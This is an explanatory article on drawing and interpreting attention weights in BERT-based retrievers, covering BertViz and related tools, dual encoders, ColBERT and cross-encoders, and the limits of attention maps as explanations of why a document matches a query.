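# Attention visualisation of BERT-based retrievers: what it shows about matching and what it cannot show

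## What is a BERT-based retriever, and where does it use attention?

A retriever is the part of a search system that selects a few documents from a large collection in response to a query. Older retrievers compare words, while a BERT-based retriever compares vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes from the texts with BERT, a neural network Google researchers introduced in 2018. Inside BERT, an operation called attention mixes information between the words of a text, using numerical weights for how much each word contributes to another. Tools such as BertViz draw these weights, and people often read the drawings as explanations of why a document matched a query. Whether the drawings can explain a match depends on where the retriever uses attention and how it uses the output.

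Word matching remains the usual baseline. BM25, the standard formula, raises a document's score for each query word it contains, and raises it more for rare words than for common ones. It measures rarity by inverse document frequency (IDF), which in its simplest form is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of documents in the collection to the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word found in half of all documents gets about 0.7, and a word found in one document in ten thousand gets about 9.2. Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* that BM25 is itself a comparison of vectors. The query vector has one slot per vocabulary word, which holds the word's IDF if the word is in the query and zero otherwise. The document vector holds adjusted word counts. The score is the dot product of the two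 vectors, calculated by multiplying them slot by slot and adding up the results.

Such a formula cannot connect "bad guy" with "villain". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue for vectors that a neural network learns. However, Luan and colleagues found that BM25 could beat a BERT-based retriever on a task that depends on exact word overlap, particularly with long passages.

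Many newer retrievers build on much larger models designed to generate text, but small encoders similar to BERT are still competitive. *UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) describes an encoder with 179 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Only models with at least 1.5 billion parameters score higher than it on BEIR, a set of retrieval benchmarks.

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) uses the query "average snowfall nyc" and the document "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." as an example. The document contains all three query words, along with the answer the searcher wants, "75 cm", which is not in the query.

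### Tokens

BERT splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) also uses special tokens, which don't stand for any word in the text. [CLS] starts every input, and its final vector serves as a summary when a task needs one vector for the whole input. [SEP] marks the end of a text or the boundary between two texts. [MASK] hides a token during pre-training, the first round of training, which uses books and Wikipedia. Pre-training picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with [MASK], and trains the network to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides.

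Chen and colleagues print each word of their example as one token. In lower case, and with the full stop as a token too, the two inputs of a retriever that encodes query and document separately are:

```
[CLS] average snowfall nyc [SEP]
[CLS] the average snowfall is 75 cm per year in nyc . [SEP]
```

That makes 5 tokens for the query and 13 for the document. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of the input. At this stage, the vectors for "snowfall" in the query and in the document differ only because the word is in a different position in each.

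### One attention head

Attention makes a token's vector depend on its neighbours. BERT uses the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined for machine translation. An attention head holds three learned matrices. It multiplies the vector of every token $i$ by each of them and obtains a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The "query" here has nothing to do with the search query. Every token of a document has a query vector as well.) To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token $j$ in the same input, divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of these vectors, and converts the results into shares with the softmax function:

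$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The shares $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1, and those that one token gives out sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

As an invented example that ignores the special tokens, suppose that a head updating "snowfall" in the query gets scaled dot products of 1 for "average", 2 for "snowfall" and 0 for "nyc". The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The head's output for "snowfall" blends the three tokens' value vectors in those proportions. Because the weights must sum to 1, the head distributes the same total weight across the input even when no token is very useful.

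An attention map is a plot of all the attention weights of one head for one input. The snowfall document has 13 tokens, so its map contains 13 × 13 = 169 weights.

### Layers and the residual stream

BERT runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output matrix $W^O$:

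$$\text{MultiHead}_i = [z_i^{1};\, z_i^{2};\, \dots;\, z_i^{H}]\, W^O$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads. BERT-base, the standard smaller version, has 12 heads, which each output 64 numbers, so the joined vector again has 768. A feed-forward layer, made of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them, then processes each token separately. Attention is therefore the only step in BERT where one token's vector can influence another's.

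Neither step overwrites the vector that a token already has. Each adds its output to that vector, and a normalisation step then rescales the sum:

$$x \leftarrow \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the "residual stream" as a running vector for each token. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. Chen and colleagues apply this description to retrievers. A head in an early layer can affect one in a much later layer because what the early head adds to the stream remains there, in some form, for the later head to use.

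BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads and 110 million parameters. A smaller version, DistilBERT, is common in research on retrievers. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's general design but halved the number of layers. They initialised the small model with every second layer of BERT, then trained it to reproduce BERT's predictions. DistilBERT has 6 layers of 12 heads and 66 million parameters. Each head produces one attention map per pass over a text, so BERT-base produces 144 maps and DistilBERT 72. For the snowfall document, the 72 maps contain 12,168 weights.

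### Three ways to compare a query with a document

A dual encoder, or bi-encoder, runs the query and the document through BERT separately, reduces each to a single vector, and scores the pair by the dot product:

$$s(q,d) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_D(d)$$

Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever DPR is a dual encoder with two BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages. *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling* (Hofstätter, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces TAS-B, a dual encoder built on DistilBERT. Interpretability researchers often study TAS-B because it is small. Dual encoders are fast because a document's vector does not depend on the query, so the system can compute all document vectors in advance and encode only the query at search time. TAS-B needs about 64 milliseconds to search nearly nine million passages on a single graphics card.

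Pooling turns the token vectors into one text vector. DPR and TAS-B use the final [CLS] vector, while *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages the vectors of all tokens by default. Neither method works well before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pre-trained model to a task. Devlin and colleagues had warned that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary at that stage. Reimers and Gurevych compared similarity scores with human ratings on seven sets of sentence pairs. Before fine-tuning, the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 29 for [CLS] and 55 for the mean. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older type that gives a word the same vector in every context, scored 61. Fine-tuning on labelled sentence pairs raised the mean-pooled model to 75, and according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), [CLS] then trails the mean only slightly.

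The choice of pooling rule matters more for reading attention maps than those last figures suggest. Under [CLS] pooling, a document's words affect the score only through what attention carries into [CLS], directly or through other tokens. Under mean pooling, every token's final vector also contributes to the score directly. Retrievers built on text-generating models use the last token's vector instead. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) explains that tokens in such models attend only to earlier tokens, so a [CLS] at the front would receive nothing from the text.

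Late interaction also encodes the two texts separately, but it keeps one vector per token and compares the vectors afterwards. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced it. Their model places a marker, [Q] or [D], after [CLS] to distinguish queries from documents, and it fills short queries up to 32 tokens with [MASK], which gives the model extra vectors to match with. The snowfall pair becomes:

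```
[CLS] [Q] average snowfall nyc [SEP] [MASK] [MASK] ... (26 times)
[CLS] [D] the average snowfall is 75 cm per year in nyc . [SEP]
```

After BERT, a further learned matrix shrinks each vector from 768 numbers to 128, and ColBERT scales the results to length 1. It also throws away the vectors of punctuation marks, so the full stop goes and 13 document vectors remain. The score, known as MaxSim, is

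$$S(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; E_{q_i} \cdot E_{d_j}$$

For each of the 32 query vectors, MaxSim takes the highest similarity to any of the 13 document vectors, then adds up the 32 maxima. Because all vectors have length 1, each similarity lies between −1 and 1, and the total cannot exceed 32. Like attention, MaxSim compares tokens by dot products, but it is a separate step with no softmax, value vectors or trainable parameters.

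A cross-encoder puts both texts into one input, so that their tokens can attend to each other:

```
[CLS] average snowfall nyc [SEP] the average snowfall is 75 cm per year in nyc . [SEP]
```

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, feed the final [CLS] vector of such an input to a small classifier, which outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. This approach is accurate but slow, because every pair of texts needs its own pass through the network. Reimers and Gurevych report that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours with a BERT cross-encoder and about 5 seconds when each sentence is encoded separately. In Khattab and Zaharia's tests, a BERT-base cross-encoder took 10.7 seconds to re-rank 1,000 passages, while ColBERT took 61 milliseconds. ColBERT scored only slightly lower, with 34.9 against 36.0 for their best-trained BERT-base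 cross-encoder, on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards placing the first relevant passage near the top. Search systems therefore tend to use cross-encoders only to re-order a short list that a faster method has already found.

### Training on MS MARCO

Pre-training involves no search queries, so a retriever has to learn what counts as relevant during fine-tuning. Most models in this field learn it from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset. To build it, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled 1,010,916 questions from Bing's search logs and extracted 8,841,823 passages from web pages that Bing returned for them. Human editors wrote answers and marked the passages they had used. They did not have to mark every useful passage, so an unmarked one may well contain the answer too. Nogueira and Cho note that a query has one relevant passage on average.

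Training also needs passages that are not relevant, and MS MARCO labels none as such. Nogueira and Cho take them from the unmarked passages among the top 1,000 that BM25 finds. Khattab and Zaharia train ColBERT on triples of a query $q$, a relevant passage $d^+$ and a non-relevant passage $d^-$, and adjust the model to lower the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S(q,d^+)}}{e^{S(q,d^+)} + e^{S(q,d^-)}}$$

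which shrinks as the score of the relevant passage pulls ahead of the other. Karpukhin and colleagues, who trained DPR on question-answering datasets and not on MS MARCO, use the same kind of loss with many more non-relevant passages in the denominator. Most of these come free of charge, because the right passage for one question in a training batch is a wrong passage for the other 127. For TAS-B, Hofstätter and colleagues set the relevance labels aside. They had stronger models, several cross-encoders and a ColBERT, score pairs of passages, and trained TAS-B to reproduce the difference between the two scores.

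All these procedures correct the final score without constraining how the model computes it. None of them rewards a head for giving high weight to the words a person would call important, though a head may learn to do so if it helps the score.

### Matching behaviour and two kinds of explanation

A retriever's matching behaviour is how particular words in the query and the document raise the score. For the snowfall pair, we might ask whether "nyc" counts for more than "average", as IDF would suggest, or whether a document with "New York City" would score as well. "75 cm" may also help, although nothing in the query resembles it. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) similarly describes earlier research on ColBERT as a study of term importance and of exact and soft matching. An exact match pairs a word with itself, and a soft match pairs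 it with a different word of related meaning.

*A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (2020) defines a query token's match in ColBERT as the document token that supplies its maximum in the MaxSim sum. A dual encoder's score is the dot product of two pooled vectors, which doesn't pair query tokens with document tokens, so any statement about which words matched has to come from further analysis.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually arrived at its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an attention map of the snowfall document shows a heavy line from [CLS] to "snowfall". Most readers would find that convincing. But if deleting "snowfall" left the score almost unchanged while deleting "per" lowered it sharply,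 there would be good reason to doubt that the map was faithful.

Looking at an attention map more closely would not show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have no connection with the model's reasoning. On their account, a map that marks some words as more important than others is a claim about the model that researchers can test, for instance by erasing the marked words. They do not expect any explanation to pass every such test, because an explanation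 simpler than the model must leave something out. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs.

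## How does BertViz draw attention, and how is it applied to a retriever?

BertViz is an open-source tool that draws attention weights as lines between the tokens of a text. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented it for BERT and for GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. Vig built on a visualiser that Llion Jones wrote in 2017 for Google's Tensor2Tensor library. Jones's tool drew the attention heads of one layer on top of each other, in models that use one network to read a text and another to write one. Vig adapted it to models with a single network and added a "model view" of all the heads at once and a "neuron view" of the arithmetic inside one head.

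### The head view

Vig calls Jones's style of drawing the "head view" in the *BertViz* documentation. It lists the input tokens twice, in a left and a right column, and draws a line from every token on the left to every token on the right. The head updates the vector of the token on the left using information from the tokens on the right. A heavier line means a larger attention weight. Colour only identifies the head, so a user can view several heads of a layer together. The user chooses the layer and the heads at the top of the screen, and can select a single token to see only its lines.

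A dual encoder reads the query and the document separately, so the left and right columns hold the same text, rather than the query on the left and the document on the right.

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate one head's attention weights for the query "average snowfall nyc".

| From ↓ to → | [CLS] | average | snowfall | nyc | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
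| average | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| snowfall | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| nyc | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Each row shows where one token gets its information. [CLS] gets 40% from "snowfall", 30% from "nyc", and 10% each from itself, "average" and [SEP]. The token "average" gets 60% from "snowfall", 15% each from itself and [SEP], and 5% each from [CLS] and "nyc". The row for "snowfall" is more even, with 30% from "average", 25% from "nyc", 20% each from itself and [SEP], and 5% from [CLS]. The token "nyc" gets 40% from [SEP], 35% from "snowfall", 15% from itself, and 5% each from [CLS] and "average". [SEP] gets 80% from itself and 5% from each of the others.

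Unlike the rows, the columns do not sum to 1. The "snowfall" column sums to 1.60 and the [CLS] column to 0.30. The weights also depend on direction, with 0.60 from "average" to "snowfall" but 0.30 from "snowfall" to "average". The head view draws each of the 25 weights as a line, and the heaviest line joins [SEP] to itself, which has no obvious connection with snow in New York. If the head were in the last layer of a retriever with [CLS] pooling, only the top row could affect the score.

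The head view is useful for examining a head that already looks interesting. In one GPT-2 head, Vig found that each word attended to the word before it. Another head linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor" in two otherwise similar passages. Vig took this as a sign that the model may encode a gender bias, and suggested that finding such a head could help control the bias.

### The model view and the neuron view

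The model view shows all the heads as small pictures in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head. Clicking a picture enlarges it and shows its tokens. This view is good for finding heads by the rough shape of their attention. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) automatically sorts BERT's heads into a few such shapes. When the weights are plotted as a table, some heads show a diagonal stripe because each token attends to itself or a near neighbour. Others show a vertical stripe because most tokens attend to the same one, and others spread their weights fairly evenly.

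Vig demonstrates the model view on paraphrase detection, where BERT reads two sentences in one input and decides whether they mean the same thing. Heads that link the two sentences show a cross-hatched pattern, and Vig gives head 3.0 as an example. Looking for this pattern would also work for a cross-encoder, but not for a dual encoder.

The neuron view shows how one head computes its attention weights. For a token that the user selects, it displays the query vector, every token's key vector, the element-wise product of the query with each key, the resulting dot products and the weights after the softmax. Positive numbers are blue and negative ones orange, with stronger colour for larger magnitudes. Vig used this view on head 1.10 of GPT-2 and saw that attention faded with distance and that the query vectors were nearly the same for every word. The weights therefore seemed to depend much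 more on position than on content. Only a few vector elements appeared to cause the fading.

This kind of check would be useful for a retriever too. A heavy line between "average" and "snowfall" could reflect a connection in meaning, or it could come from a head that always attends to the next word, since the two words are adjacent.

### Drawing the attention of a retriever

BertViz works with most models in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. The main examples in its documentation load general-purpose models that were not trained for search. To study a retriever, the user has to load the retriever's own weights, since fine-tuning can change what the heads do. DPR has two networks, so the user has to load the weights for each.

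The user also has to choose how the library computes attention. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several implementations of the same calculation. The basic one, "eager", stores the full table of weights in memory. The faster ones rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic, and the default, SDPA, does not return the table that BertViz needs. Requesting the weights under SDPA now produces only a warning. Older versions of the library switched to eager automatically in this case, according to the documentation in *Add support for sdpa (#28802)*, the change that brought SDPA to BERT. The BertViz sample code requests the weights without choosing an implementation, so it may fail with a current version of the library.

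For a retriever that encodes both texts with the same network, the following code runs the snowfall query and document separately and opens a model view for each:

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModel
from bertviz import model_view

name = "..."  # the retriever's own weights
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")

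for text in ["average snowfall nyc",
             "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC."]:
    inputs = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")
    outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
    tokens = tokenizer.convert_ids_to_tokens(inputs["input_ids"][0])
    model_view(outputs.attentions, tokens)
```

Replacing `model_view` with `head_view` opens the head view with the same data. For Devlin and colleagues' BERT, the library returns one block of weights per layer, arranged by text, head, attending token and attended token. For the snowfall document, BERT-base gives 12 blocks of 1 × 12 × 13 × 13 numbers. The BertViz sample code takes the last item of the output as the weights. Selecting them by name, as above, is safer because Hugging Face's *Model outputs* lists `attentions` as optional, and if the model returned no weights, the last item would be something else.

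The input has to match what the retriever normally gets, including the special tokens. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) says that most dual encoders read a passage as the title of its article, then [SEP], then the text. Leaving out the title can change every map. With such a passage, BertViz's filter for two-sentence inputs can separate the title from the text. ColBERT needs its [Q] or [D] marker, and its queries also need their [MASK] padding. Typing "[Q]" into an ordinary BERT tokenizer does not work, because the tokenizer splits it into a bracket, a letter and another bracket. With the padding, each map of the three-word snowfall query has 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights instead of 25.

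Running one text at a time keeps padding tokens out of the drawing. A program adds these tokens to the shorter texts when it processes several together. The model should also be in evaluation mode, the default after loading, because in training mode BERT randomly sets about a tenth of the attention weights to zero.

A simple way to catch mistakes is to compute the score from the same two runs that produced the drawings. For a retriever with [CLS] pooling, this score is the dot product of the two final [CLS] vectors. If it differs from the retriever's usual score by more than a rounding error, the drawings show the attention for a different input or model.

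BertViz also has practical limits. The neuron view needs the query and key vectors, which the library does not return, so Vig wrote modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) that provide them. This view does not work for a retriever built on DistilBERT, such as TAS-B, without further programming. Vig designed the tool for short texts, and it can become slow or crash with long ones. A passage of 150 tokens has 22,500 weights in every map. Users can leave out layers to make the tool faster, but then they see only part of the model.

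### The selection problem

BERT-base produces 144 attention maps for one text, so a query and a document give 288. BERT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 768 for the pair. Someone who looks through that many maps will probably find one that fits what they already believe about the match.

One head with a heavy line from [CLS] to "snowfall" in the document is poor evidence that the model singles out that word. If each of the 144 heads gave its largest [CLS] weight to one of the 13 tokens at random, about 11 heads would give it to "snowfall", about 11 to "per", and about 33 to one of the three words that also occur in the query. Real heads do not assign weights at random, so the true numbers will differ.

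Readers can rarely tell from a published picture how much searching went into choosing it. Vig's illustration of the model view for BERT shows 24 of the 144 attention maps, leaving out layers 4 to 11 and heads 6 to 11. This is reasonable for demonstrating a tool, and Vig notes the omission in the caption. But the missing maps matter if the aim is to explain a match, because they might show heads attending to quite different words.

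One precaution is to choose a head using some pairs of texts and then examine it on other pairs. It also helps to report how many other heads fit the description equally well. Both steps can be done with existing tools, but BertViz draws one input at a time, so checking hundreds of texts by eye is impractical.

### Tools that cover many inputs

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this limitation by drawing the query and key vectors from many texts in a single picture. Each head has its own scatter plot, where every token appears as two points, one for its query vector and one for its key vector. These vectors have 64 dimensions in BERT, so the tool reduces them to two or three with standard methods. When one token's query point lies close to another's key point, the attention weight between them tends to be high.

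Distance and attention do not correspond exactly, partly because the vectors differ in length. In some heads the two kinds of points also form separate clouds, which makes them hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues move the clouds together by adding the same vector $v$ to every key. For a query vector $q$, each dot product then becomes

$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$$

The extra term $q \cdot v$ is the same for every token $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The attention weights don't change, but the plot becomes easier to read.

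Before building AttentionViz, Yeh and colleagues asked five machine learning researchers how they might use attention visualisations. One said that visualisation helps to formulate hypotheses to test, a more modest use than explaining an output. Another hoped to notice when a model was "looking at the wrong thing" despite giving the right answer. For a retriever, this use assumes that attention weights show what the score depends on, an assumption AttentionViz does not test. Yeh and colleagues note that their account covers the attention weights between pairs of tokens but not the information that flows between them.

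In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) went further with a tool that shows how a head behaves across a whole dataset. They developed it at Anthropic for the company's text-generating model, Claude Haiku 3.5. A user starts from a plot of all heads, ranked by measures such as how often a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The user then picks a head and reads the texts where its attention weights are highest. Other displays show estimates of which features of the two tokens caused a weight and what the head passed on as a result.

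A head's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs can be misleading, as one of their examples shows. Earlier work had identified a head that helps to measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". But when they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the maps nor the feature estimates had shown. Likewise, a retriever head that seems to connect a place with a quantity in the snowfall document might do something else on most documents.

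A token's vector can also contain information that the word printed next to the line does not show. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector of "a", which contributed to the weight. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The same difficulty arises with BERT, where a line to "year" in a late layer leads to a vector that may contain a good deal of information about snow, New York and the number 75.

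These tools make it harder to mistake one striking example for a general pattern, but a user can still search all the heads for one that fits a preferred explanation. Using HeadVis on a retriever also takes extra work, because Luger and colleagues released the interface with a specification for the programs behind it, and anyone studying their own model has to supply those programs.

### Published uses on retrievers

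No published study appears to use BertViz itself on a dual encoder or on ColBERT. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) covers a 2020 study in which Zhan and colleagues examined attention maps, but their model was a cross-encoder. They found large and apparently redundant weights on [CLS] and [SEP]. The ColBERT study in the same survey uses the similarities between query and document tokens. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) recommends using these similarities to inspect the parts of a score. BertViz does not draw them because ColBERT computes them after the last attention layer.

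The closest work on a dual encoder averages attention instead of drawing it. *Entity-Conditioned Question Generation for Robust Attention Distribution in Neural Information Retrieval* (2022) measured DPR's attention over 10,000 passages. DPR attended more to the first sentence than to later ones, so names late in a passage tended to get little weight. After extra training on artificial questions, some written about particular names, DPR put 1.8% more attention on the later sentences than ordinary DPR did.

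The entropy of attention, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly, rose from 3.97 in ordinary DPR to 4.10 after the mixed training. If entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, this corresponds to spreading attention equally over about 60 tokens instead of 53. With artificial questions that did not target names, entropy fell to 3.80. These averages over 10,000 passages are much better evidence of a general tendency than a single map, but they do not by themselves show that the change in attention affected which passages DPR found.

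The closest work on ColBERT, *ColBERT-Att* (2026), changes the model by adding attention weights to the MaxSim formula as a measure of how important each query and document token is. The researchers tested it on five topics from LoTTE, a set of specialised search tasks, and counted how often a relevant document was among the first five results. Adding both query and document weights raised this figure by 0.15 to 1.13 percentage points on four topics and left it unchanged on science. Attention weights therefore seem to contain a little information about importance that MaxSim can use. The result does not show that ordinary ColBERT treats heavily attended words as important, because its MaxSim formula contains no attention weights.

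### Three kinds of claim

People use the same attention map to support three quite different kinds of statement, which need different evidence.

A descriptive claim is about the weights themselves, for instance that head 2.3 attends to words that occur more than once in the text. One map can show this for one text, and counting over many texts can establish it in general. For example, *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (2022) compared the weights that [CLS] gives to words in the last layer with the IDF of those words, over a test set of queries. Before fine-tuning, most heads gave more weight to common words, and the highest positive correlation was only 0.078. After fine-tuning, some heads gave more weight to rare words, with correlations of up to 0.531. These figures support a description of particular heads in one model, and they show that a map of plain BERT could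 badly misrepresent a fine-tuned one.

An importance claim is about the document's score, for example that "snowfall" raised it, but an attention map does not contain the score. A dual encoder produces the same document maps for every query, so these maps alone cannot show why the document matched "average snowfall nyc" better than "average rainfall nyc". In the *BertViz* documentation, Vig cautions that visualising attention weights does not necessarily explain a prediction directly, and recommends other tools for estimating how each input token affects the output. A basic test is to remove or replace "snowfall" and recompute the score.

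A mechanism claim is about how the model produces the score, for instance that head 2.3 computes the match. This cannot be literally true of a dual encoder, because the dot product comes after both networks have finished. A more careful claim is that head 2.3 moves information about "snowfall" into [CLS] and that the score depends on it. To support that, researchers would have to change the head's output while keeping the words the same, and measure how much the score changes.

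## Can an attention map show query words attending to document words?

A retriever's attention map cannot show query words attending to document words. Dual encoders and ColBERT run the query and the document through BERT separately, and an attention head computes weights only between tokens of the same input. No head therefore has a weight from "snowfall" in the query to "snowfall" in the document. Cross-encoders do have such weights because they read both texts together. Researchers have studied these weights closely, but only some of their findings can apply to retrievers.

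### Why the weights do not exist

For the snowfall pair, each head of a dual encoder produces 25 weights for the query and 169 for the document. A cross-encoder joins the two texts into 17 tokens, which gives 289 weights per head. Of these, 33 go from the three query words to the eleven document tokens between the separators, and 33 go the other way. The dual encoder has no counterpart to these 66 weights.

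When a retriever encodes the query and document separately, there are no attention weights between their words. This is true even if it uses the same network for both texts or puts them in one batch, because the program computes attention for each text on its own. The model first compares the two texts in the final scoring step. A plot of ColBERT's token similarities can look a lot like an attention map, but ColBERT computes these similarities from finished vectors, without passing information between the texts.

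### The joined-input error

BertViz's head view can show lines from query words to document words for a dual encoder, even though the retriever never computes that attention. This happens when a user gives the tokenizer the query and the document as a pair and runs the result through the dual encoder's network. The tokenizer accepts pairs, and the network raises no error.

Joining the document to the query can change the attention weights a lot. In the earlier invented example, a head updating "snowfall" in the query got scaled dot products of 1 for "average", 2 for "snowfall" and 0 for "nyc", so the weight of "snowfall" on itself was 0.67. Suppose that the user now adds the document, that the same three words get the same dot products there, and that the other eight document tokens get 0. The sum of the exponentials grows from 11.11 to 30.21, so "snowfall" in the query now has a weight of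 0.24 on itself and 0.24 on its copy in the document. A reader would see a clear line between the two copies and take it for a match, but the map would no longer show the weight of 0.67 that the retriever uses.

Joining the texts also moves every document token four positions along and, in BERT, labels it as part of a second text. These changes affect all later layers. The joined run produces only one [CLS] vector, but a dual encoder needs two to compute a score, so anyone who tries to recompute the retriever's score from this run will notice the mistake.

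The lines between query and document words may still look sensible. In one of BERT's original pre-training tasks, the model received two sentences joined by [SEP] and predicted whether they appeared next to each other. Some heads may therefore link words across [SEP] whether or not the retriever uses those links.

In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019) measured how much attention between the query and the passage can matter. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on MS MARCO, once with the two texts joined as a single input and once with each encoded separately. They scored both versions by MRR@10, the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. The joined version scored 0.337 and the separate version 0.043, which is close to random. They concluded that BERT was unsuitable for encoding texts separately. With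 different training, DPR and TAS-B later did well with separate encoding, even though it leaves out the attention between texts that the joined version relied on.

Seeing query words attend to document words requires a model trained as a cross-encoder. Its attention maps concern only the re-ordering of results, so they cannot show why the retriever picked the document.

### Early findings in cross-encoders

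Qiao and colleagues also used 100 MS MARCO queries to examine which tokens received attention in their joined model. [CLS] and [SEP] received the most. Stop words (very common words such as "the") received as much attention as other words, but removing them did not affect the ranking. The researchers also removed one ordinary word at random from each passage. Most removals barely changed the score, but a few lowered it from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The influential words were often query words or close paraphrases, such as "macchiato" and "coffee" for a question about macchiato. Removing words identified what mattered to the score much better than the attention totals did.

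In *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a cross-encoder built on BERT-base, which put redundant attention on tokens that occur in many documents, such as full stops. The distribution of attention did not differ significantly between relevant and irrelevant passages. They also concluded that query tokens collect information from the document, while the vectors of document tokens do not depend on the query.

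Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, measured token importance using noise instead of attention weights. They mixed noise into the token vectors after a given layer of BERT-large and estimated which tokens had to stay intact to preserve the prediction. For a question about the pH of water, these included "ph" and "water" but also "acid" and "neutral". Among the top 50 passages for a query, the important tokens in the query and the passage overlapped more when the passage ranked higher, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between overlap and list position. Exact word matching therefore still seems to matter, alongside matching by meaning.

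In the same study, [CLS] gathered evidence mainly after layer 16 of 24, especially in the last layer. Earlier studies of BERT had found heavy attention to [CLS] in the early layers. Jiang and colleagues consider these findings compatible because attention to a token and its importance for the prediction are different quantities. They also found that the model favours the beginning of a passage. When they reversed the sentence order, the share of queries with a relevant passage ranked first fell from 27.6% to 18.1%.

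### A version of BM25 inside MiniLM

None of these studies traced a match from a particular head to the score, but Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) did in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. They studied a cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a small relative of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. They built pairs of documents that differed by one addition. For example, they took "Quebec is a small city in Canada." and appended either "Quebec" or the related word "Toronto". They used a form of patching to find the heads that carried the effect of the extra word to the score.

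Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 do the matching. In these heads, a token attends strongly to copies of itself and mildly to words of similar meaning. The correlation between attention weight and similarity in meaning averaged 0.50 in these heads and 0.13 in the others. The sum of a query word's attention weights to all document tokens is therefore a rough count of how often the document mentions that word or a similar one. When Lu and colleagues replaced the output of the thirteen heads with an average, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

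BM25 adds less to a document's score for each further occurrence of a word, and in most of the matching heads, the total attention to the word also grows by less each time. The softmax alone can produce this effect. If each copy of "snowfall" contributes 7.39 to the sum of exponentials and the rest of the input contributes 20, one copy gets a weight of 0.27, two copies together get 0.42, and three get 0.53.

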